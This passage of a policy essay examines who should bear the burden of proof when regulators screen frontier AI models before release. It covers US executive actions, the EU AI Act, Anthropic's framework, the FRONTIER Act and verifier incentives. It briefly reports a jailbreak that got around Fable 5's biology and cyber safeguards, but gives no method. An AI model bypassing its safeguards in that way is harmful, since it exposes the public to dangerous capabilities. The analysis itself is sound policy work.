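The deadline clause would remove another obstacle by letting the developer release the model without penalty if CAISI missed its statutory deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". There is a fair argument for the clause, since without it Congress could halt new models by underfunding CAISI, and no official would have to give a reason. But the words "other constraints" are very broad and might even cover a delay the developer had caused by handing over the model late.

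Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded. If the regulator were too busy, she says, "the model ships". She acknowledges that OpenAI's design keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and the public, and she considers that aim legitimate. But she thinks the design does so by removing the only hard stop on release. She proposes either funding CAISI in line with the number of models it must evaluate or replacing automatic release with a time-limited extension.

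If the model can go on sale when an extension runs out, an overloaded agency may miss the second deadline too, but if the agency can keep renewing the extension, release would no longer be the default. A sensible compromise would be a single extension of fixed length, which CAISI could use only if it specified which tests remained and why it had not finished them. This would delay a safe model by a few weeks and require the agency to admit that it was behind. The American AI Security Act, which allows 30 days and possibly 30 more, comes close to this.

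The extension would achieve much less under OpenAI's scheme than under one where the regulator could hold back a model, because it would give CAISI time to finish a report that the developer could ignore. The report might still warn customers or help people who later sued, but it would prevent a false negative only if the developer acted on it.

### Executive Order 14409 and its secret threshold

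President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, the same date that appears on OpenAI's blueprint. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, designates models that reach the threshold as "covered frontier models".

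A participating developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners receive the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before this limited release, and the public may have to wait longer for the model.

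The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. According to Just Security, a legal publication, the administration could lawfully have created such a requirement only by using an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

The order doesn't require anyone to prove anything. It sets no standard for danger or safety and provides for no verdict at the end of the 30 days. If officials found something alarming on the last day, the order would give them no power to stop the release. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so the NSA would not designate Heron for its knowledge of pathogens. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow,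 or the review may be too short to find the risks.

The administration completed the framework by its 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reported that the selected group of technology companies shown the framework largely excluded smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish it. The White House still had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that even which models the framework covers remained unclear.

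Suppose the NSA director designates a model that its developer considers no better at hacking than models already on sale. The developer might want to argue that the benchmark measures the wrong skills, that the testers made a mistake or that the model's score falls below the threshold. It can't make these arguments properly without seeing the benchmark, the score and the threshold, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". The order also offers no appeal and states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

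The developer can refuse to take part, but the lack of an appeal is harmless only if refusing has no consequences. A government with other powers over the company can use them to penalize a refusal.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that officials could publish the rules while keeping the tests secret. For decades, the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls on encryption but classified its assessment methods. She proposes that the government publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure. A developer that disagreed would receive a written explanation, with narrow redactions for national security, and could appeal to a different authority. When the review period ended, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and stated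 its grounds. This would give developers something definite to contest while keeping the test questions out of their training data.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used stronger powers. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. It had also given a small number of trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of the same model without strict biology and cyber safeguards. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, including to foreign nationals on its staff, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains.

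Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. Anthropic complained that his letter gave no specific details. It understood that the real cause was a jailbreak, for which the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software flaws. It maintained that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models.

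The government did not have to prove its case to anyone outside the executive branch. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the general law that lets companies challenge federal agencies in court, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. Six days after the suspension, Rep. Liccardo was still asking for the order's legal authority, factual basis and technical evaluation in his office's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026).

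Anthropic, by contrast, had to satisfy Lutnick before it could restore access. On 26 June he allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5, after he determined that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that he cited progress in daily talks and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

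By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers to detect and block dangerous requests. CyberScoop reported that CAISI had tested the new safeguards and that Anthropic expected them to block the techniques in question 99.9% of the time. They would also flag harmless requests for help with code more often. According to GovConWire, Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That wording fits a licensing system better than a voluntary one.

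It is still unclear whether the suspension was justified. The Center for AI Safety gives a reason to think it might have been, which is that Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so an easy way around Fable 5's safeguards could have been serious. Amazon researchers had reportedly found one, but Anthropic described it as narrow, and the government did not publish evidence that would show who was right.

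If the government had needed to persuade a judge that Fable 5 was more likely than not dangerous, evidence as thin as Anthropic described would probably have failed. If the government had needed to show only serious doubts, the same evidence might have supported a short hold while CAISI tested the jailbreak. Under either standard, Anthropic would have seen the evidence and had a chance to answer it. A duty to show cause need not have prevented a quick response, because a judge could have issued a temporary order within hours if waiting seemed too dangerous.

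### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. It had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and the models' capabilities, and the government asked it to begin with a limited preview. On 26 June it released the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. According to the Center for American Progress, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

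Neither side published evidence of danger or safety, and nobody announced a standard the models had to meet. The government had no obligation to justify its request. OpenAI could legally have refused, and two explanations for why it cooperated may well both be true. The Center for American Progress argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI said cooperation was the best route to wider access, but objected that such a process should not become the "long-term default", as RANE reported.

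Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, described the result as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approving models, in remarks to Politico quoted by PYMNTS. De Mooy adds that the episode left basic timing rules undefined, including when a review starts, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. The harm to OpenAI was nevertheless modest. A limited preview also has some merit when the government has doubts about a model, because it lets testers learn more while few people can misuse the model. The government could keep that option but be required to give reasons for using it.

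The administration has since put more emphasis on self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord in which the companies volunteered to adopt internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to put minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

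Under these commitments, the government makes no formal decision before a release, so neither side bears a burden of proof. But Congress has not taken away the export-control power that Lutnick used in June, and developers still have no published standard for when an official might use it again.

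## Presumptions and split burdens

Supporters of a split burden want each side to carry the part it can manage. They argue that the developer should supply the evidence, because it has the model and the staff who built it, and that a regulator with the power to stop a release should have to justify using it. Splitting the burden this way doesn't settle which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and the main proposals differ on this.

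One way to split the burden of proof is for the law to presume that a model is risky if it exceeds a threshold. The threshold is usually an amount of computation used in training, because the developer can count it before anyone has tested the model. The developer has to show that a model above the threshold is not risky, while the regulator has to show that a model below it is.

Suppose 1 in 50 models above a size threshold is dangerous, but only 1 in 5,000 below it. On the earlier figures, referral is justified when the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 500. A regulator that knew nothing else about the models should therefore refer the large ones and release the small ones. A presumption does this while letting either side show that a particular model is an exception. But if 1 in 300 of the smaller models were dangerous, the regulator should refer those too, because releasing them by default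 would let dangerous models through.

### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union already uses a presumption of this kind, though not to decide on releases. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as specific to the most advanced models and able to affect the EU market significantly. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

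The current text of the Act, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If these do not persuade the Commission, it must reject them, and the model keeps its classification. The provider therefore bears both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion.

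A provider's arguments must concern what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). An argument based only on safeguards would presumably fail.

For models below the threshold, the Commission bears the burden of proof. It can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

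If Heron's training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the evidence about its advice on pathogens was evenly balanced, its developer would fail to rebut the presumption. If the training took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, the same evidence would probably not be enough for the Commission to designate Heron.

In either case, the classification would determine the developer's duties but wouldn't keep Heron off the market, because the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had separate powers to demand information, get access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It needs its own grounds to use these powers against a particular model. The EU has therefore put the burden on the provider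 for classification and largely on the regulator for intervention.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that developers allocate computing resources well before training, so they may know early that a model will cross the threshold. Notice may then be due before the model is finished, and any arguments a provider submits with it to contest its classification would have to rest on predictions. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of a similar problem in SB 1047.

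No attempt to rebut the presumption is well known, but some providers may have tried. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not the arguments it receives or its reasons for accepting them. The only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be a model's absence from the list. Providers may also be reluctant to try, since a company that advertises its model as the most capable on the market would find it awkward to tell the Commission that the model's abilities are modest.

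### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) splits the burden without a presumption about individual models. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

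The developer would publish its results when it released a substantially more capable model, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. It would also have to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to the unredacted report and the company's most capable models. In a published review, the evaluator would say whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. But this review covers the latest risk report, so a model could be on sale for months before an outsider had assessed it.

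A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place.

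Anthropic offers legislators a set of options they could combine for what the agency could do next. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. One optional safeguard would require the agency to sue for any of these remedies, with temporary measures or a faster lawsuit if catastrophe seemed imminent. Another, which Anthropic calls "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

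If legislators adopted both safeguards, much of the burden of persuasion would fall on the state, because the agency would have to convince a judge that a violation had occurred. That would be fairly easy for a missing report. For a dangerous model, the agency would need a finding of significant risk from the evaluator or the developer, and could not rely on its own scientists' opinion that the evaluator had been too lenient.

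The outcome would then depend on why the evidence is inconclusive. If Heron's evaluator could not reach a conclusion because the developer had given it only three days with the model, the agency could act because the evaluator had too little time. If the evaluator had all the access it wanted and still could not say whether the risk was significant, there would be no violation, and Heron would stay on sale. This gives developers a good reason to cooperate with evaluators, but it does nothing about dangers that current tests can neither confirm nor rule out.

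Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared his approach to the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that the release of frontier models "should be blocked or reversed" if they do not meet high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. The comparison fits the testing and auditing better than the burden of proof. An aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before it can sell a new design. Under the court option, an AI developer could release its model, and the government would have to prove a violation. Legislators could bring the framework closer to aviation by dropping that option and letting the agency ban deployments itself, but the agency would still need to identify a violation before doing so.

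### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give private firms a larger role. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on a new model, including the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. The report could appear at release, and nobody would have to approve it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department.

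The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines the risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it. This test is looser than the numerical limits Wasil and colleagues proposed, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree about whether a model passed.

Supporters see the looseness as an advantage. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers is better than writing technical standards into law, because good practice will change. Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, hopes the bill will create a competitive market for it.

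If an IVO determined that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, even if it was still in development. The Secretary could also act without a report from an IVO, which Anthropic's "cabined discretion" would not allow.

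A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the department. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". To keep the restriction in place, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

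This burden is lighter than it looks, because the Secretary would choose the hearing officer and make the final determination, and the bill does not define "adequate evidence". The Secretary also would not have to show that a catastrophe was likely, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Evenly balanced evidence about Heron might well meet that definition if the danger was also "present or impending".

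A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until the Secretary had made a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A court could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The Secretary would bear the burden inside the department, but the developer would bear most of it in court, because in practice it would have to persuade the judge that the order was unreasonable.

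The bill would still have given Anthropic more than it got when Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Fable 5: a look at the evidence and a hearing with a deadline. The bill would also make emergency orders the executive branch's only way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary might argue that this concern is a different ground and use export controls anyway.

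### The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint that gives the government much more of the work. It would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would publish a safety framework, and the government would set binding minimum standards for its contents. Government examiners would test models and inspect developers' practices from the start.

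Private verifiers would start work only after the government certified that enough competent ones existed. At first, a developer would choose one for each kind of risk, and the government would examine the developer too. Later, a second verifier, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's checks on whether the developer was following its framework. The government would still do some of the examinations and would always decide for itself whether the framework was good enough.

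ARI splits the burden between the developer and the government. Each framework must state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. If a safeguard's adequacy is disputed, ARI says the developer should halt until the dispute is resolved, so doubt counts against the developer. But if the standards failed to anticipate a danger, the government must use an emergency order, and doubt counts more against the government. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

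This makes some sense, because when a risk is familiar enough for the standards to cover, the developer has had notice of what it must show. An unforeseen risk gives officials more room to exaggerate or invent a danger, so a court should check their claims. However, the blueprint doesn't specify how strong an objection must be to start a dispute, or how long a dispute may last. An examiner who could halt Heron indefinitely by calling its safeguards inadequate would have almost the same power as one who could refuse it a licence.

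The table compares who bears each burden and what happens if nobody acts.

| Rule | Who produces the evidence | Who must persuade | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10²⁵ operations | Provider | Provider, to escape the extra duties | The duties apply, but the provider may release |
| EU AI Act, below 10²⁵ operations | Mainly the Commission, which can demand information | Commission, to designate the model | No extra duties unless the model has high-impact capabilities |
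| Anthropic's framework, with both safeguards | Developer and its evaluator | Agency, before a judge | The model stays on sale |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Developer, its IVO and the Secretary | Secretary at the hearing, then mostly the developer in court | The model stays on sale, and any order lapses |
| ARI, disputed safeguard | Developer and examiners | In effect, the developer | The halt continues until someone resolves the dispute |
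| ARI, emergency order | Government | Government, before a judge | The order lapses |

OpenAI's blueprint, in which the regulator can only advise, would leave the last two columns almost empty.

### Is computation a good enough sign of danger?

Critics of thresholds argue that training computation is a poor measure of danger. ARI partly agrees, because better algorithms may let smaller training runs produce models as capable as today's largest. If developers halved the computation needed for a given capability level every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would fall below a 10²⁶ threshold almost at once, and below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after a little over three years.

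A presumption handles this better than a fixed boundary because both kinds of error can be corrected. The provider of a large but harmless model can rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a small model that is dangerous. But the presumption probably corrects false positives better than false negatives. The provider of the large model knows about the mistake and has a reason to correct it, while the provider of the small one may not have noticed the danger or may prefer to keep quiet. The Act requires providers to notify the Commission if a model has high-impact capabilities, whatever its size, but counting operations does not reveal whether a provider has failed to do so.

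The Commission must also update its threshold when technology makes this necessary. Its research centre assembled experts to work on methods for identifying models with systemic risk, and one of their six reports covered computation thresholds (European Commission, *New JRC collection of external scientific reports*, 2025).

The FRONTIER Act handles the problem worse. Officials could raise its computation threshold but not lower it, although progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it. A developer whose model fell just below the threshold would avoid both the reporting duties and the emergency orders, however dangerous the model was. The spending and revenue thresholds leave another gap, because a company can produce a dangerous model without $5 billion in revenue. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, defends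 such limits because they spare smaller innovators needless red tape. That is a fair reason to exempt a harmless startup from hiring a verifier, but a poor reason to stop officials from examining its model at all.

ARI and Anthropic both suggest that a measure of capability should eventually replace or supplement computation. Such a measure would track danger more closely, but the presumption would lose its main advantage, which is that it depends on a fact the two sides can easily agree on. If they have to argue about Heron's biological capabilities before they know who bears the burden of proof, they will already be conducting much of the screen.

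### Verifiers and their clients

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay the IVOs that assess them. Sexton warns that badly designed IVOs could become rubber stamps for the industry. Anthropic calls a related problem "evaluator shopping", where developers look for the least demanding evaluator.

Suppose a verifier loses a client if it objects to that client's model, but may lose its licence, and therefore all its clients, if it clears a model that turns out to be dangerous. If the client provides a fifth of its revenue, the verifier loses less on average by clearing the model whenever the chance of losing its licence is below 1 in 5. A conscientious firm might object anyway, but it would lose business to firms that did not.

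The FRONTIER Act tries to deter leniency by letting the Commerce Department revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the department may learn of the mistake only after the harm has happened. The bill also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. This protection may help persuade firms to enter a new and frightening business, but it also removes a reason for them to be careful.

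ARI would allow limited protection from liability while the government also examined the same risks, and would reduce that protection once the public depended mainly on private verifiers. It would also route fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an IVO's revenue that could come from one developer. With a cap of one tenth, leniency would be profitable only if the chance of losing the licence were below 1 in 10. But a verifier with five clients must get at least a fifth of its revenue from one of them. There are few frontier developers, so a strict cap might leave no verifier able to comply.

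Assigning verifiers deals with the problem more directly, because a developer can't dismiss a firm it did not choose. In the final phase of ARI's proposal, the government would assign one of the two verifiers. Anthropic suggests that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases. Government examiners have no clients to lose, but ARI doubts that the government could continuously examine every developer as the industry grows. A reasonable arrangement would have private firms do much of the testing, without letting them or their clients decide who tests whom.

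### Who decides whether to release?

A split burden can also give every party a duty without making any outside party decide whether a model is released. Sexton correctly objects that the FRONTIER Act never requires an IVO or the government to judge, before a model reaches the public, whether it should be blocked. The company makes that decision, and the bill requires a large developer's safety framework to cover how it does so. The company also decides under the EU's rules and Anthropic's framework.

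The consequences are clearest when the evidence is inconclusive. Heron's developer could publish its doubts on the day of release, and its IVO might not write its next report for months. If the IVO reported that the evidence was balanced, it might see no imminent catastrophe and have nothing to refer to the Secretary. Heron would have been on sale throughout, even if it was dangerous, and everyone would have complied with the law.

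Delays in setting up the system could have the same effect. The duty to hire an IVO would begin up to a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for clients, so if it never licensed one, the duty would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* makes the related criticism that only a definition in the bill mentions the appointment of the Under Secretary who is to run the system, and that the bill's fees are meant to cover only the cost of registering developers.

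A law could split the burden without producing this gap. It could require the developer to file its evidence before release and presume that a model above the threshold needs full review. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that the model was no more dangerous than one already reviewed. A named official would have to rule by a fixed date, and the law would set the outcome if the official missed it. The EU's rules already include the presumption and the rebuttal, but use them to decide what duties a provider has. Using them to decide whether a model can be released would give the provider much more reason to contest the presumption. It would also make the Commission's mistakes much more serious, whether it wrongly blocked a model or wrongly allowed one.

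## Who holds the evidence, and whether the burden brings it out

People who disagree about the burden of persuasion mostly agree that developers know more about their models than regulators do. Those who would put the burden on developers argue that the party with the evidence should lose if the evidence is inconclusive. This argument makes most sense if the threat of losing would make the developer reveal evidence it would otherwise hide, or look for evidence it would otherwise not look for.

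Courts don't always put the burden on the better-informed party. In *Schaffer* it fell on the parents, partly because the law already gave them ways to learn what the school district knew. A regulator with similar access to a model might not need the burden to fall on the developer.

### What each side knows

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists information a developer could report, including the model's training data and objectives, the results of internal and external tests, how customers use the model, and incidents and near misses. The list also covers occasions when the company's safety procedures failed or its staff did not adopt them. An outsider might not know that some of these records exist.

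The developer also has versions of the model that the public never sees. If the regulator tests only the public version of Heron, it may get a refusal and learn little about what a user could obtain by bypassing the safeguards. Developers have more resources for testing than the regulator. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them.

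The state knows more than the developer about the people who might misuse a model. Its intelligence agencies may know which groups want biological weapons, what those groups have tried and where they got stuck. If Heron gives good advice on the step where one of those groups got stuck, an intelligence official could recognise the danger when the developer could not. Kolt and colleagues expect national security experts to propose further tests when a developer reports new biological or cyber capabilities. A developer that bears the burden of persuasion can't easily answer a concern based on secret intelligence, just as it can't contest a classified benchmark.

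Neither side knows how much Heron would help an untrained person in a laboratory. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner distinguishes uncertainty that research could remove from uncertainty that it can't. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she cites a calculation that researchers would have to feed a chemical to three million animals, and compare them with three million others, to show with 95% confidence that it causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals.

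Researchers could remove some of the uncertainty about Heron by watching novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with its help. Nobody can ethically test whether novices would succeed in starting an epidemic. A burden of proof might lead a developer to pay for the laboratory study, but when no study can answer a question, the burden only determines which side loses.

### When silence counts as bad news

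Economic theory gives one reason to expect developers to volunteer evidence. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes of apples who may keep quiet about the contents but may not lie. If the seller says a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, buyers should assume the box is empty. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, credit Paul Milgrom with the same result in 1981.

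Suppose five developers each have one model, and the models' danger scores are 1 (the safest), 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own model's score, but the regulator knows only that there is one model at each score. A full review lasts ten days for each point the regulator expects the model to score. If no developer discloses its score, the regulator expects each model to score 3, the average, and each faces a 30-day review.

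The developers with scores of 1 and 2 disclose because doing so shortens their reviews. The three remaining models have an average score of 4, so staying silent would mean a 40-day review, and the developer with a score of 3 discloses too. The last two average 4.5, so the developer with a score of 4 also does better by disclosing. Only the developer of the most dangerous model has nothing to gain by disclosing, and the regulator can now infer its score.

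A screen is coarser because it can only clear a model or refer it. If it refers every model with an expected score of 3 or more, silence leads to referral. The developers whose models score 1 and 2 then disclose, and the screen refers the other three. But if the regulator may refer a model only when its expected score is above 3, all five developers can keep quiet and release their models without referral, including the two most dangerous.

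This is a good argument for penalizing developers that withhold evidence, but a legislature could do that without moving the burden of persuasion. It could send those developers to full review and leave the burden on the regulator when a developer has submitted all the required evidence.

Grossman's result also depends on conditions that often don't hold for frontier models. Buyers must be able to check the seller's statements at no cost and must know that the seller has the information. Dranove and Jin add other conditions, including costless disclosure and quality that has a single dimension.

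The most serious problem is that the developer may not know how dangerous its model is. Suppose half the developers at each score have run no tests, and the regulator can't tell which ones. Developers that know their models score 4 or 5 can then withhold their results and pass as untested. The regulator would expect a model with no disclosed results to score about 3.4, so it would review the model for 34 days, rather than the 40 or 50 days that would follow disclosure. Developers with the most worrying results get shorter reviews because other firms have not tested their models.

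A regulator can repeat a test to check Heron's score, but it can't easily check how hard the developer tried to draw out dangerous capabilities. Grossman gives a similar example in which a patient can verify where a doctor trained, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world".

When quality is too costly to verify, Grossman suggests that a warranty can take the place of disclosure. A seller that won't fully cover breakdowns gives buyers a reason to suspect its product. A warranty would work poorly for a model that could help start an epidemic, because the damage could exceed the developer's assets.

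The cost of disclosure is probably a smaller obstacle. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to write a report, and confidential filing would protect most of its trade secrets. But disclosing test results could also damage the whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this reasoning to explain why even the makers of less harmful cigarettes did not want to disclose the long-term harm of smoking. The developer of a relatively safe model might similarly withhold results that would alarm regulators about every model, including its own.

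### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer may do better by not looking for it. Wagner found a similar incentive in American lawsuits over toxic products, where victims must produce scientific evidence that the product caused their illness. They have little evidence if the manufacturer has done no research. Testing may produce evidence against the manufacturer, and courts don't reliably protect manufacturers that have tested thoroughly. Wagner therefore thinks it rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance, and she reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce.

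A regulator that has to prove danger is in much the same position as those victims. Suppose releasing Heron now would earn its developer $100 million more than releasing it after full review, and a thorough test has a 30% chance of showing enough danger to justify a referral. If the regulator has no other evidence, Heron would pass the screening without the test, so running it would cost the developer an expected $30 million on top of the price of the test itself. If the developer has to persuade the regulator, and a reassuring result would be enough, the same test would earn the developer an expected $70 million.

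Wagner (2004) later extended the argument to regulation. She argued that existing laws fail to make firms assess the harm they may cause, and impose more regulation on those that do. Anthropic's "cabined discretion" option could create some of the same incentive not to look for harm, because the agency could act on a developer's own finding of significant risk, although it could also act if the developer skipped a required evaluation.

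Frontier developers probably have more reason to test than chemical manufacturers do. They need to know what a model can do to sell it, and testing its skill at programming or biology partly shows how dangerous it is. Kolt and colleagues note that leading developers already publish some safety information. Wagner acknowledges that her argument may not apply to harms that appear immediately or leave a distinctive trace. A cyberattack through an API may leave records on the developer's computers, but one using downloaded weights would not.

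The incentive to avoid testing is strongest where a test is expensive and has no commercial use. One example is a long laboratory study with novices, which might be the only study that could settle an inconclusive case.

A duty to disclose results can further discourage testing. Dranove and Jin describe theoretical work in which sellers that must reveal everything they learn choose to learn less. A drug company, for example, might do fewer studies of side effects. The law therefore needs to require tests as well as disclosure. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts treat a failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance, even if nobody can show an injury. A simpler remedy at a screen is to refer any model whose developer has not completed the required tests.

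### How much testing a standard produces

Putting the burden on the developer does not guarantee more testing, because the amount of testing also depends on the standard of proof. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research and an evaluator that decides whether to approve the firm's product. Each research result raises or lowers their shared estimate of the chance that the product is good.

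The firm wants approval whether the product is good or bad, so it values research only as a way to persuade. It stops researching and applies for approval as soon as the estimate reaches the evaluator's standard. It gives up if the estimate falls so low that more research is unlikely to be worth the cost. Henry and Ottaviani prove that a higher standard also makes the firm give up sooner, while the product still looks fairly promising.

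The table shows results from a simplified version of their model, with no cost of delay, for 100 AI models like Heron. Each has a 60% chance of being acceptably safe before testing. The cost of testing is set so that a developer facing a 90% standard gives up when the estimated chance that its AI model is acceptably safe falls to 20%. The other figures follow from their model.

| Chance of safety needed for clearance | Estimate at which the developer gives up | Average amount of testing (90% standard = 1) | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models referred |
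|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Clearance comes without testing | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 20% | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 99% | 39% | 1.2 | Fewer than 1 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 70%, so it never starts | 0 | 0 | 60 |

If the regulator must show that danger is more likely than not, the outcome matches the first row. The developer is already above the 50% it needs, so it has no reason to test. Under a 90% or 99% standard, it tests. At 99.9%, success is so unlikely that the developer accepts full review without testing. The screen then has no false negatives, but only because it sends every model to full review.

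In the model, only the estimate needed for clearance matters, not which party bears the burden. A developer that had to show its system was more likely than not to be safe would do no testing either, because it would already have met that standard.

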